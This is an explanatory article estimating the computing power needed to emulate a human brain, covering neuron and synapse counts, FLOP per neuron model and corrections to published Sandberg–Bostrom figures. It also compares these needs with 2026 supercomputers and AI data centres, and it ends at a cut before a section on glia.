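# The computing power needed to emulate a human brain or to find an intelligent design by search

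## What is being estimated, and in what units

Whole-brain emulation, often called mind uploading, is a proposal to scan a brain in detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or mouse brain. Another proposed route to a machine with human abilities is search, in which a program generates many candidate designs, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Natural selection produced the human brain in roughly this way.

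Forecasters are interested in both routes because neither seems to require much understanding of how intelligence works. The main obstacle appears to be getting enough computing power, which has been getting cheaper for decades. If forecasters can work out how much computing power is needed, they can extend that trend to estimate when it will become affordable. Published estimates of the amount differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because researchers disagree about the brain and partly because they have estimated different quantities under the same name.

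### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that carries and processes electrical signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect input from other cells. If the combined input pushes the voltage across the neuron's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond, which travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where the arriving spike usually releases chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is called plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds and others persist for hours or days; neuroscientists think the lasting ones underlie learning and memory.

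*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Some 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are harder to count. Estimates range from 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion (10^14 to 10^15), or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The most precise figure is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, the greater part of the cortex. The tenfold uncertainty about the whole brain's synapse count carries over to any estimate of computing power that assumes a fixed number of operations per synapse.

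### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one computer run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. The level determines which details the emulation must reproduce. An emulator for an old computer, for example, reproduces the bits in its memory and what the processor does to them, but not the electronics underneath. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain could be left out in the same way.

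They also give a formal version. Take a system S whose state x changes in steps according to a rule f, with inputs I and outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has its own state X, rule F and output function G. T simulates S if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree without anyone tuning G, because the two systems work the same way.

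Taken strictly, this definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies diverge. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so the brain very plausibly is too. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way that the original brain might have.

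Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) trained on a person's diary. The program may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so good imitation on familiar topics is weak evidence of emulation. A model can also qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one, so Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match a biological reference.

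Emulation might need little theory because it focuses on low-level dynamics. In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the builders need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which each one changes from moment to moment, but they do not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. Somebody must still learn how every relevant type of component behaves and find the right settings for each.

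### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Many sources write FLOPS for the rate, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP.

Multiplying a rate by a time gives a total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that running a human mind takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, near enough 10^9, so thirty years of that mind's activity comes to

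10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s could complete the same total in about 12 days, if the work can run faster than real time. One that performs 10^12 FLOP/s would need about 30,000 years. A machine below the required rate can still run an emulation if it has enough memory, but the emulated brain will run more slowly than a biological one.

### Search by trial and error

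An automated search works on candidates, which are designs written in a form that a computer can build and run. The program scores each candidate with a fitness function, applies a selection rule to discard the low scorers, and makes altered copies of the rest. It then repeats these steps on the new batch. When the alterations imitate biological mutation and recombination, researchers call the method a genetic algorithm.

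Neuroscientists already use such searches on a small scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2007 project in which Druckmann and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to fit models of single neurons. Each candidate was a set of values for the model's parameters. The fitness function compared features of the simulated cell, such as its spike rate and spike shape, with the mean and standard deviation of the same features in recordings of real cells.

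In its simplest form the cost of a search is

total FLOP = number of candidates × FLOP to test each one,

and the cost of a test is the rate at which the candidate runs multiplied by how long it must run before its score means anything. That last factor can swamp everything else. Take a model neuron that costs 1,000 FLOP per simulated millisecond, which is within the range for models that track ion channels. A one-second test costs 10^6 FLOP, and a million candidates cost 10^12 FLOP, about a millisecond's work for a modern AI chip at full speed. Now let each candidate be a whole mind that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs thirty years of experience before anyone can judge it. A million of those cost 10^30 FLOP. The number of candidates is the same and the bill is 18 orders of magnitude larger.

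Nobody knows in advance how many candidates a search for human-level intelligence would have to test. Evolution is the only known search of this kind to have succeeded, so people have tried to estimate how much computation it took.

### Three quantities that go by one name

"The computing power of the human brain" can refer to at least three things.

One quantity is the computing rate needed to run an emulation, in FLOP/s. It depends on the smallest kind of part the model simulates, so Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

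Another quantity is the computing rate sufficient to match, by any method, what a person can do. Estimates of this rate are called functional estimates. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without modelling neurons, and the rest of human ability may likewise be achievable with less computation than the brain uses. A working emulation would be a program with human abilities, so the rate it needs is an upper limit on the minimum rate needed for those abilities. Emulation could need much more than that minimum, so a low functional estimate is no reason to think that it needs little computing power.

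Another quantity is the total computation needed to find a working design, measured in FLOP. It is used during development, and the finished design could take little computation to run even if the search for it took an enormous amount.

A computer that passes a functional estimate could run the right program if somebody had that program. People often wrongly conclude that human-level AI must therefore be close. Developing an emulation also takes computing power, because modellers must fit their models to data before running them. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this out of their estimates because it varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method for them to give a reliable general figure.

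### Numerical precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and the number's precision is how finely those bits can distinguish values. A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) has about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number (FP16) has about three, and a 4-bit number (FP4) can take at most 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement to and from memory, so the same chip can process many more of them per second.

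A computer's speed in FLOP/s depends heavily on the numerical precision used. Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, can perform 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The highest figure is about 126 times the lowest. Precision can also change which machine ranks higher. On the standard 64-bit benchmark, China's LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the American El Capitan 1.8 × 10^18. On a test that mixes in lower precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 × 10^18 and LineShine only 7.9 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*.

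The precision a brain model needs depends on the model. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic when they estimate speed and 32-bit numbers when they estimate memory. Rounding to 16 bits can cause errors. A resting neuron's voltage is near −65 millivolts, where neighbouring 16-bit floating-point (FP16) values are 0.0625 millivolts apart. If a program added 0.02 millivolts at every time step, the voltage would never change, because each result would round back to the starting value. Programmers can avoid this by keeping the running value in a longer format, which takes more memory. Comparing a brain model's requirement with a machine's rating makes sense only if both figures refer to the same precision.

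### The scale of current machines

The usual unit for AI hardware is the Nvidia H100, an accelerator (a chip that does many simple arithmetic steps in parallel). Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at just over 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 10^15 per chip. Newer chips are faster. Dividing Lux's figures by its roughly 4,000 accelerators gives about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each at 8 bits, though only about 8 × 10^13 at 64 bits.

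LineShine, in Shenzhen, was still the fastest conventional supercomputer in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking (TOP500, 2026). Its speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s was measured on a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of linear equations.

The largest AI data centres are much more powerful, at least at the precisions AI uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the largest in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

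| Machine | Kind of figure | FLOP/s | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 | 16-bit, theoretical peak | 10^15 | about 30 years |
| LineShine | 64-bit, measured | 2.2 × 10^18 | about 5 days |
| Colossus 2 | 16-bit, theoretical peak | 1.5 × 10^21 | about 11 minutes |

The last row may somewhat overstate the computing power that a single program could use on Colossus 2, because Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre whether or not a network connects them.

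Peak speed is also a poor guide to performance on work that moves a lot of data. On a second TOP500 benchmark, in which memory access and communication between processors take up most of the time, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its headline speed. Brain models are prone to the same slowdown, since a spike in one neuron may have to reach thousands of others spread across many chips. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Colossus 2's nominal speed is about 150 times that, but the report identifies memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

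## Computing cost at each level of biological detail

Most estimates of the computing rate needed to emulate a brain come from a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOP per update × updates per second.

An emulation can divide the brain into parts such as neurons, synapses, short stretches of dendrite or protein molecules. At each update, the program works out each part's new state from its old state and the signals from its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the most common approach, and the examples they list differ mainly in what they count. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, each carrying 100 five-bit signals a second, and estimated about 10^17 operations a second. In 2006, Tuszynski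 counted the protein units in microtubules, the filaments that help a cell keep its shape, and treated each unit as a bit that can switch in about a nanosecond, which raises the total to 10^28 operations a second.

AI Impacts (2015), a project that compiles evidence for forecasts about AI, reproduced the list without reviewing it and warned that some entries did not look credible. The multiplication is easy in every case, but the choice of parts needs justification, and the final figure does not show how strong that justification is.

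### From populations of neurons to single molecules

For their own estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom apply the method at a series of increasingly detailed levels. At the coarsest level for which they give a computing rate, the model tracks the average activity of each of 10^8 populations of neurons and ignores individual spikes. A spiking network model tracks every neuron and synapse but treats each neuron as a single unit with a simple rule for when it fires. At the level they call electrophysiology, the model divides each neuron into compartments small enough to have one voltage throughout and calculates the currents through each compartment's ion channels (pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through).

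The metabolome level adds the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in every compartment, and the proteome level raises the number of chemicals to about 1,000 by including proteins. More detailed models would track the states of protein complexes, then their locations in the cell, and finally every molecule separately.

| Level of detail | Parts | FLOP per part per step | Steps per second | Published FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
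|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^19 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^20 |
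| Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Most participants in the workshop behind these estimates expected emulation to need a level of detail from the spiking network to the metabolome. Sandberg and Bostrom also list two coarser levels, at which the parts are brain regions or abstract modules of thought, and a finer one that includes quantum effects, but they give no computing rate for any of these. Coarse models need less computing power but more theory, because replacing a brain region with a simple module requires knowing what the region computes. The basic mechanics of molecules, by contrast, is well understood.

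From the spiking network to the electrophysiology model, the published computing rate rises 10,000-fold while the memory hardly changes, so the extra computation comes from doing more calculations on a similar amount of data. A synapse in the spiking network takes eight bytes, four to record which neurons it connects and four for its current state. A compartment in the electrophysiology model takes ten bytes, one for each of ten state variables (quantities that change as the model runs, such as voltage).

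These memory figures are on the low side. One byte can represent only 256 values, and storing each of the ten variables as a 32-bit number would take 4 × 10^16 bytes. A four-byte address can label only about 4.3 billion neurons, too few for a human brain unless the program uses a compact scheme, such as numbering nearby cells separately. However, 10^15 is the top of the range for the number of synapses, and a count of 10^14 would cut the spiking network's memory to 8 × 10^14 bytes.

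A program that updates every stored value at every step must also fetch every value at every step. For the spiking network, that means moving 8 × 10^15 bytes a thousand times a second, or 8 × 10^18 bytes a second. The electrophysiology model needs 10^20 bytes a second. Fiala's 2007 estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom include in their list, is also a data rate rather than a FLOP/s figure. It comes to about 2.6 × 10^17 bytes a second for 10^14 synapses updated every 10 milliseconds.

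At the molecular level, estimates of the computing power needed are too large to be useful for planning. Colossus 2, at its nominal peak of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, would need around 2 × 10^14 years to simulate one second of brain activity, thousands of times the age of the universe. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on very fast hardware, but an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open and close. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular simulation to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for models that need less computing power.

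### What one neuron costs

For the cost of a single update, much of the literature relies on one paper. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the floating-point operations needed to run various neuron models for one millisecond of simulated time. He assumed that the computer uses the simplest numerical method, in which

new value = old value + step length × rate of change.

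The cost per millisecond is then the cost of one step multiplied by the number of steps in a millisecond.

The cheapest model is the integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage v drifts towards a resting value and moves up or down with the input current I. With a one-millisecond step, the update is

v(t+1) = v(t) + I + a − b v(t),

where a and b are constants. If v reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets v. The update takes four arithmetic operations and the check against the threshold takes another, for a total of five.

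Izhikevich had proposed a slightly richer model the year before. It adds a recovery variable u, which rises after a spike and holds the voltage down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I,  du/dt = a(bv − u),

with a reset of both variables after each spike. This takes 13 operations per millisecond. By choosing four constants, Izhikevich could make it reproduce all 20 of the firing patterns he looked at, including bursts and spikes that follow the end of an inhibitory input. The integrate-and-fire neuron manages only three.

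Neither model represents the physical process that produces a spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, does. Its main equation adds up the currents across the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak, each with a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which the current reverses. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, of the form

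dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m,

in which the opening rate α and closing rate β depend on voltage, mostly through exponentials. There are six exponentials in the standard version. Izhikevich allowed ten operations for each, so they account for about half of the 120 operations he counted per step. The step has to be short because the model traces the shape of the spike itself.

| Model | FLOP per step | Step length (ms) | FLOP per simulated ms |
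|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Wilson (four polynomial equations) | 45 | 0.25 | 180 |
| Morris-Lecar (two equations with ion currents) | 60 | 0.1 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 1,200 |

By this count, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 92 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. Its equations need about nine times as many operations per time step, and its time step is a tenth as long. The factor of ten from the shorter step is disputable, because Izhikevich chose each model's step to give what he judged reasonable accuracy instead of applying the same error standard to all the models.

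In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long (2014) used three numerical methods to find the time step each model needs for accurate solutions during regular spiking. They found that the integrate-and-fire model still needed the least computation, while the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models needed similar amounts. Drawing on both papers, Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for integrate-and-fire and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley. For Izhikevich's model they give 10 to 40 with coarse steps and hundreds or thousands when accuracy matters, so the figure of 13 is best read as a minimum.

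This disagreement may not matter much for a whole brain. Izhikevich's counts cover a neuron with no dendrites or synapses. Simulating 10^11 such neurons takes 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 1,200. Updating 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second takes much more, 10^19 FLOP/s at ten operations per update. The choice of neuron model begins to matter when the model has many compartments per neuron, or when the program uses less computation to handle synapses.

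### Sums that do not close

Multiplying the inputs to the spiking-network estimate (10^15 connections × 10 operations × 10^3 steps a second) also gives 10^19, but Sandberg and Bostrom published 10^18. Their total would be right for 10^14 connections, the low end of current estimates, but they assumed 10^15. AI Impacts later repeated the error, listing 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 as the requirements for the three levels that the workshop participants found most plausible. The corrected figure of 10^19 matches the estimate for a human-scale simulation in the web edition of the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

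The electrophysiology estimate depends on how one reads its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 compartments with ten state variables each, a cost of 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment", and 10^4 steps a second. To get their 10^22, one has to count compartments as the parts and charge 10^3 operations for every step:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22.

But there are ten steps in a millisecond. If the operation count really is per millisecond, each compartment needs 10^6 operations a second and the total is 10^21 operations a second. If instead the ten state variables are the parts and each needs 10^3 operations per step, the total is 10^23.

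The reading that gives 10^21 has the best support, because 10^3 operations per millisecond is close to Izhikevich's 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. His figure is for a model with four state variables, and scaling it up to ten would give about 3 × 10^21, still below the published number. The difference affects comparisons with real machines. A rate of 1.2 × 10^21 is just within Colossus 2's nominal peak, while a model that needs 10^22 would run about seven times slower than a brain, even with the machine at full speed.

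The electrophysiology and metabolome estimates also use different operation counts per variable. The electrophysiology estimate uses 10^3 operations per step for all ten variables in a compartment, or 100 per variable, while the metabolome estimate uses 10^3 for each concentration. At 100 operations per variable, the metabolome would need 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, so this difference accounts for a factor of ten in the gap between the published estimates.

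A separate Hodgkin-Huxley estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix has a larger error. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, then multiplies the 10^15 compartments by Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 floating-point operations to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But Izhikevich's figure is per millisecond, so the total should be a thousand times higher, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The error makes a detailed model of every dendrite appear to need as little computing power as a spiking network.

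The same entry allows 14 bytes per compartment, for four variables and ten parameters. That comes to

10^15 × 14 × 8 = 1.12 × 10^17 bits,

but the published figure is 1.12 × 10^28. The two differ by exactly 10^11, the number of neurons, so Sandberg and Bostrom may have multiplied by it twice. The corrected figure is 1.4 × 10^16 bytes, close to the 10^16 they give for electrophysiology. Once corrected, both the speed and the memory in the appendix agree fairly well with the main estimate.

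Sandberg and Bostrom make another slip in their estimate for models that divide the brain's volume into a grid, which may be necessary if chemicals or electric fields between cells matter. They calculate that the grid would have 1.4 × 10^18 cubes with 10-micrometre sides, but 1.4 litres holds only 1.4 × 10^12 cubes of that size. Their figure would be correct for cubes with 0.1-micrometre sides.

### Which inputs matter most

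The number of neurons is the most precisely known input. Using 86 billion instead of 10^11 lowers an estimate of the total computing power by only 14%. The tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses affects the estimate far more.

The time step matters at least as much. A smaller step improves accuracy, but halving it doubles the number of updates to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom assume one-millisecond steps for a spiking network, though they also argue that it is probably cautious to assume a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, in case the brain uses the exact timing of spikes. The spiking network would need 10^20 FLOP/s with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a model of individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than that. When only spike timing matters, programs can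 reduce the need for short steps by storing the exact time of each spike separately from the main clock.

A program can use different step lengths for different processes. Changes in gene expression take minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a model of them could use longer steps, provided it does not follow individual protein molecules. For their proteome figure, they nevertheless assume that all 10^19 concentrations need 10^4 updates a second. If one update a second were enough for all of them, the computing power needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Some proteins act much faster than that, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but the published figures for the chemical levels do not include this reduction.

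The number of compartments per neuron has the widest range. Under a common guideline, each compartment is a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades to about 37% of its starting value, so the voltage differs by only about 5% from one compartment to the next. This gives compartments of 100 to 200 micrometres for typical dendrites, but heavily branched stretches may need compartments of 10 micrometres or shorter. A centimetre of dendrite would need 50 to 100 compartments at the longer lengths and 1,000 at 10 micrometres. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^4 per neuron comes from a different rule of thumb, roughly one compartment per synapse.

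Zanichelli and colleagues note that in many situations modellers think two to five compartments are enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other. At Izhikevich's price for Hodgkin-Huxley, the totals for 10^11 neurons are:

| Compartments per neuron | FLOP/s, without synapses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

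Cutting the number of compartments per neuron from 10,000 to five reduces the computation for the neurons by a factor of 2,000. The total falls by less than that if the program still updates every synapse at every step. With 10^15 synapses, ten operations per update and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the synapses would take 10^20 FLOP/s, well over a hundred times as much as the five-compartment neurons.

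### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

A synapse in a quiet part of the brain may go a second or more without receiving a spike. In some models, the program can calculate the synapse's state later in one step, so recalculating it a thousand times in that second wastes computation.

Take a synapse that weakens with use. In one common model, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, each spike uses up part of a store of resources, and the store then refills. If a fraction x₀ remains just after a spike at time t₀, and the store refills exponentially with time constant τ, then at a later time t the fraction is

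x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀) e^(−(t − t₀)/τ).

The program saves x₀ and t₀ and does no further work on the synapse until the next spike arrives, when it evaluates the formula. If an exponential takes ten operations, this requires about 15 operations per spike. Following the recovery in one-millisecond steps would take around three operations per step, or 3,000 a second. At one spike per second, the formula is exact and needs about 1/200 as many operations.

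The change to the multiplicative method is simple. For each synapse, the average firing rate F replaces the number of time steps per second:

synapse cost = number of synapses × FLOP per spike × F.

The saving is the number of steps per second divided by F, if an update costs the same either way. At one-millisecond steps it is a factor of 1,000 for neurons that fire once a second and a factor of ten for neurons that fire 100 times a second. With ten operations per update throughout, the choice of rule and the uncertainty about synapse numbers produce a wide range for the same kind of network:

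| Synapses | When the program updates them | FLOP/s for synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | every 0.1 ms | 10^20 |
| 10^15 | every 1 ms | 10^19 |
| 10^14 | every 1 ms | 10^18 |
| 10^15 | at each spike, 10 per second | 10^17 |
| 10^15 | at each spike, 1 per second | 10^16 |
| 10^14 | at each spike, 1 per second | 10^15 |

The neurons still have to be paid for. Sandberg and Bostrom give formulas, which they take from a 2007 review by Brette and colleagues, for the cost of one second of simulated time. In a time-driven simulation, which advances all the neurons by one step at a time, the cost is about

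c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p.

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron and dt the length of the time step. Each neuron update takes c_U of computation, and each delivery of a spike through a synapse takes c_P. The time step appears only in the term for neurons, so even a program that updates its neurons at fixed intervals can skip synapse updates between spikes.

For a human brain with 10^4 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, neuron updates and spike deliveries each occur 10^15 times a second. If an update takes 13 operations and a delivery takes ten, the total is 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 400 times less than the corrected figure for a spiking network. Using single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons raises the total to 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, most of it for neuron updates. In this kind of program, the dispute over how many operations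 a simple neuron model takes does affect the total.

An event-driven simulation goes further and has no fixed clock. It keeps a queue of coming spikes, jumps straight to the next one and updates only the neuron that receives it. The cost is about

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p.

Here c_Q is the computation needed to add a spike to the queue and remove it. Sandberg and Bostrom do not define c_S, but it is presumably the computation needed to work out when the receiving neuron will next fire. Although the formula no longer includes the time step, this version saves little computation over the time-driven one. A neuron with 10^4 synapses that each deliver one spike a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. The program therefore updates the neuron about as often as a time-driven simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps would, and it also has to manage the queue. Most of the saving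 comes from not updating individual synapses while they are idle, which is most of the time.

Simulating learning takes more computation. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. A straightforward program has to update the synapse when either neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of events it must process.

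Updating synapses only at spikes can reduce the computation for a spiking network by up to a factor of a thousand, but the method needs a formula for what happens between spikes, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not have one. Some neurons are also joined by gap junctions, channels that pass current directly from cell to cell whether or not the cells spike. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that gap junctions, or synapses between dendrites, make the computing requirement much higher than the formulas for estimating it suggest. In a detailed neuron model, every compartment exchanges current with its neighbours all the time, so a brain model with 10,000 compartments per neuron has to keep updating all 10^15 of them, and its computing requirement stays near 10^21 FLOP/s.

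## Which biological details an emulation must include

A model that tracks small molecules in every compartment needs up to a million times as much computing power as a spiking network. The computing power needed for an emulation therefore depends mainly on which biological details affect what the brain does and which a model could leave out.

### Scale separation and the noise floor

A model can leave out fine detail if the detail affects the rest of the system only through averages or other summary quantities. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a model can predict the laser's behaviour accurately using only the growth and decay of the large-scale patterns of light. A turbulent fluid has no such gap between scales, so an accurate prediction must include the smallest eddies.

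Whole-brain emulation assumes that at some scale between atoms and whole brain regions, a model can leave out the finer detail and still reproduce what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom think this might be possible at the synapse, where a few variables for strength and recent use could replace the chemistry, or at the level of molecular concentrations, without tracking individual molecules. They consider it less likely that a model could ignore individual neurons and track only minicolumns, small vertical groups of cells in the cortex. In one experiment they cite, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. A model that averaged that neuron's activity with its neighbours' could have missed this influence.

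Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike, and heat jostles every molecule, so even two physically identical brains would diverge while both behaved normally. Chaos amplifies a model's small errors just as it amplifies this noise, so chaos alone doesn't make every detail matter.

By the same standard, a digital computer can represent the brain's analogue voltages adequately in discrete steps. Voltages recorded outside neurons have background noise of tens of microvolts. A 14-bit number can cover a 100-millivolt range in steps of about 6 microvolts, which is finer than the noise.

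The criterion works best for random errors. In the earlier 16-bit rounding example, each error was no larger than this background noise, but the errors all had the same sign, so the voltage never moved. Leaving out a hormone or a slow chemical signal could likewise push a model steadily in one direction, even if the effect at any moment were too small to notice. Some sensory cells also detect faint signals better with a little noise, so an emulation may have to add random disturbances of roughly the right size. Sandberg and Bostrom expect ordinary pseudorandom numbers to be good enough.

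### Computation in dendrites

The simplest neuron models add up a cell's inputs as if they all arrived at one point. When neighbouring synapses on a real dendrite are active together, their combined effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects, so a single branch can act a little like a network of its own. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that such a one-compartment model might be unable to capture this. They also cited a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which found that models with a few compartments could perform most computations of known biological importance, except possibly some processing in dendrites.

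In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much more complex one neuron is than a simple adding unit by the size of the artificial neural network needed to predict its output. They used a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long branching dendrites, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes to the model's synapses, recorded its output, and trained networks to predict that output from the incoming spikes, one millisecond at a time.

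The first test of the method used an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted it very well from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. A thorough search of fully connected networks did not find one that fitted the pyramidal cell. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

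Beniaguev and colleagues report a score of 0.991 for predicting spikes. This is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The score somewhat overstates the network's accuracy because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second has 999 empty milliseconds for every spike, so false alarms in 0.2% of them would produce two false spikes for each real one.

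Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, a synaptic receptor whose current depends on the local voltage and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the full cell required a network of five to eight layers. Without NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough. The deep network also predicted the cell's responses to inputs very different from those in its training.

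These results are evidence against one-compartment models of cortical pyramidal cells, at least where spike timing matters. An emulation may not need to simulate every compartment, however, since the trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the model it copied. Each of the network's six layers after the first still needs at least 128 × 128 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or about 2 × 10^5 operations per millisecond for all six. Running one such network for each of the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex would take at least 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Hodgkin-Huxley models with 10,000 compartments per neuron would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

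Because the network learned from a model, not a living cell, it cannot reproduce anything the model leaves out. It is also unclear how such a network should change as learning alters the cell's synapses. According to *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the study was done, matching the cell took about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons, but nobody yet knows how much of this capacity the brain uses.

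### Chemical signals, gap junctions and glia

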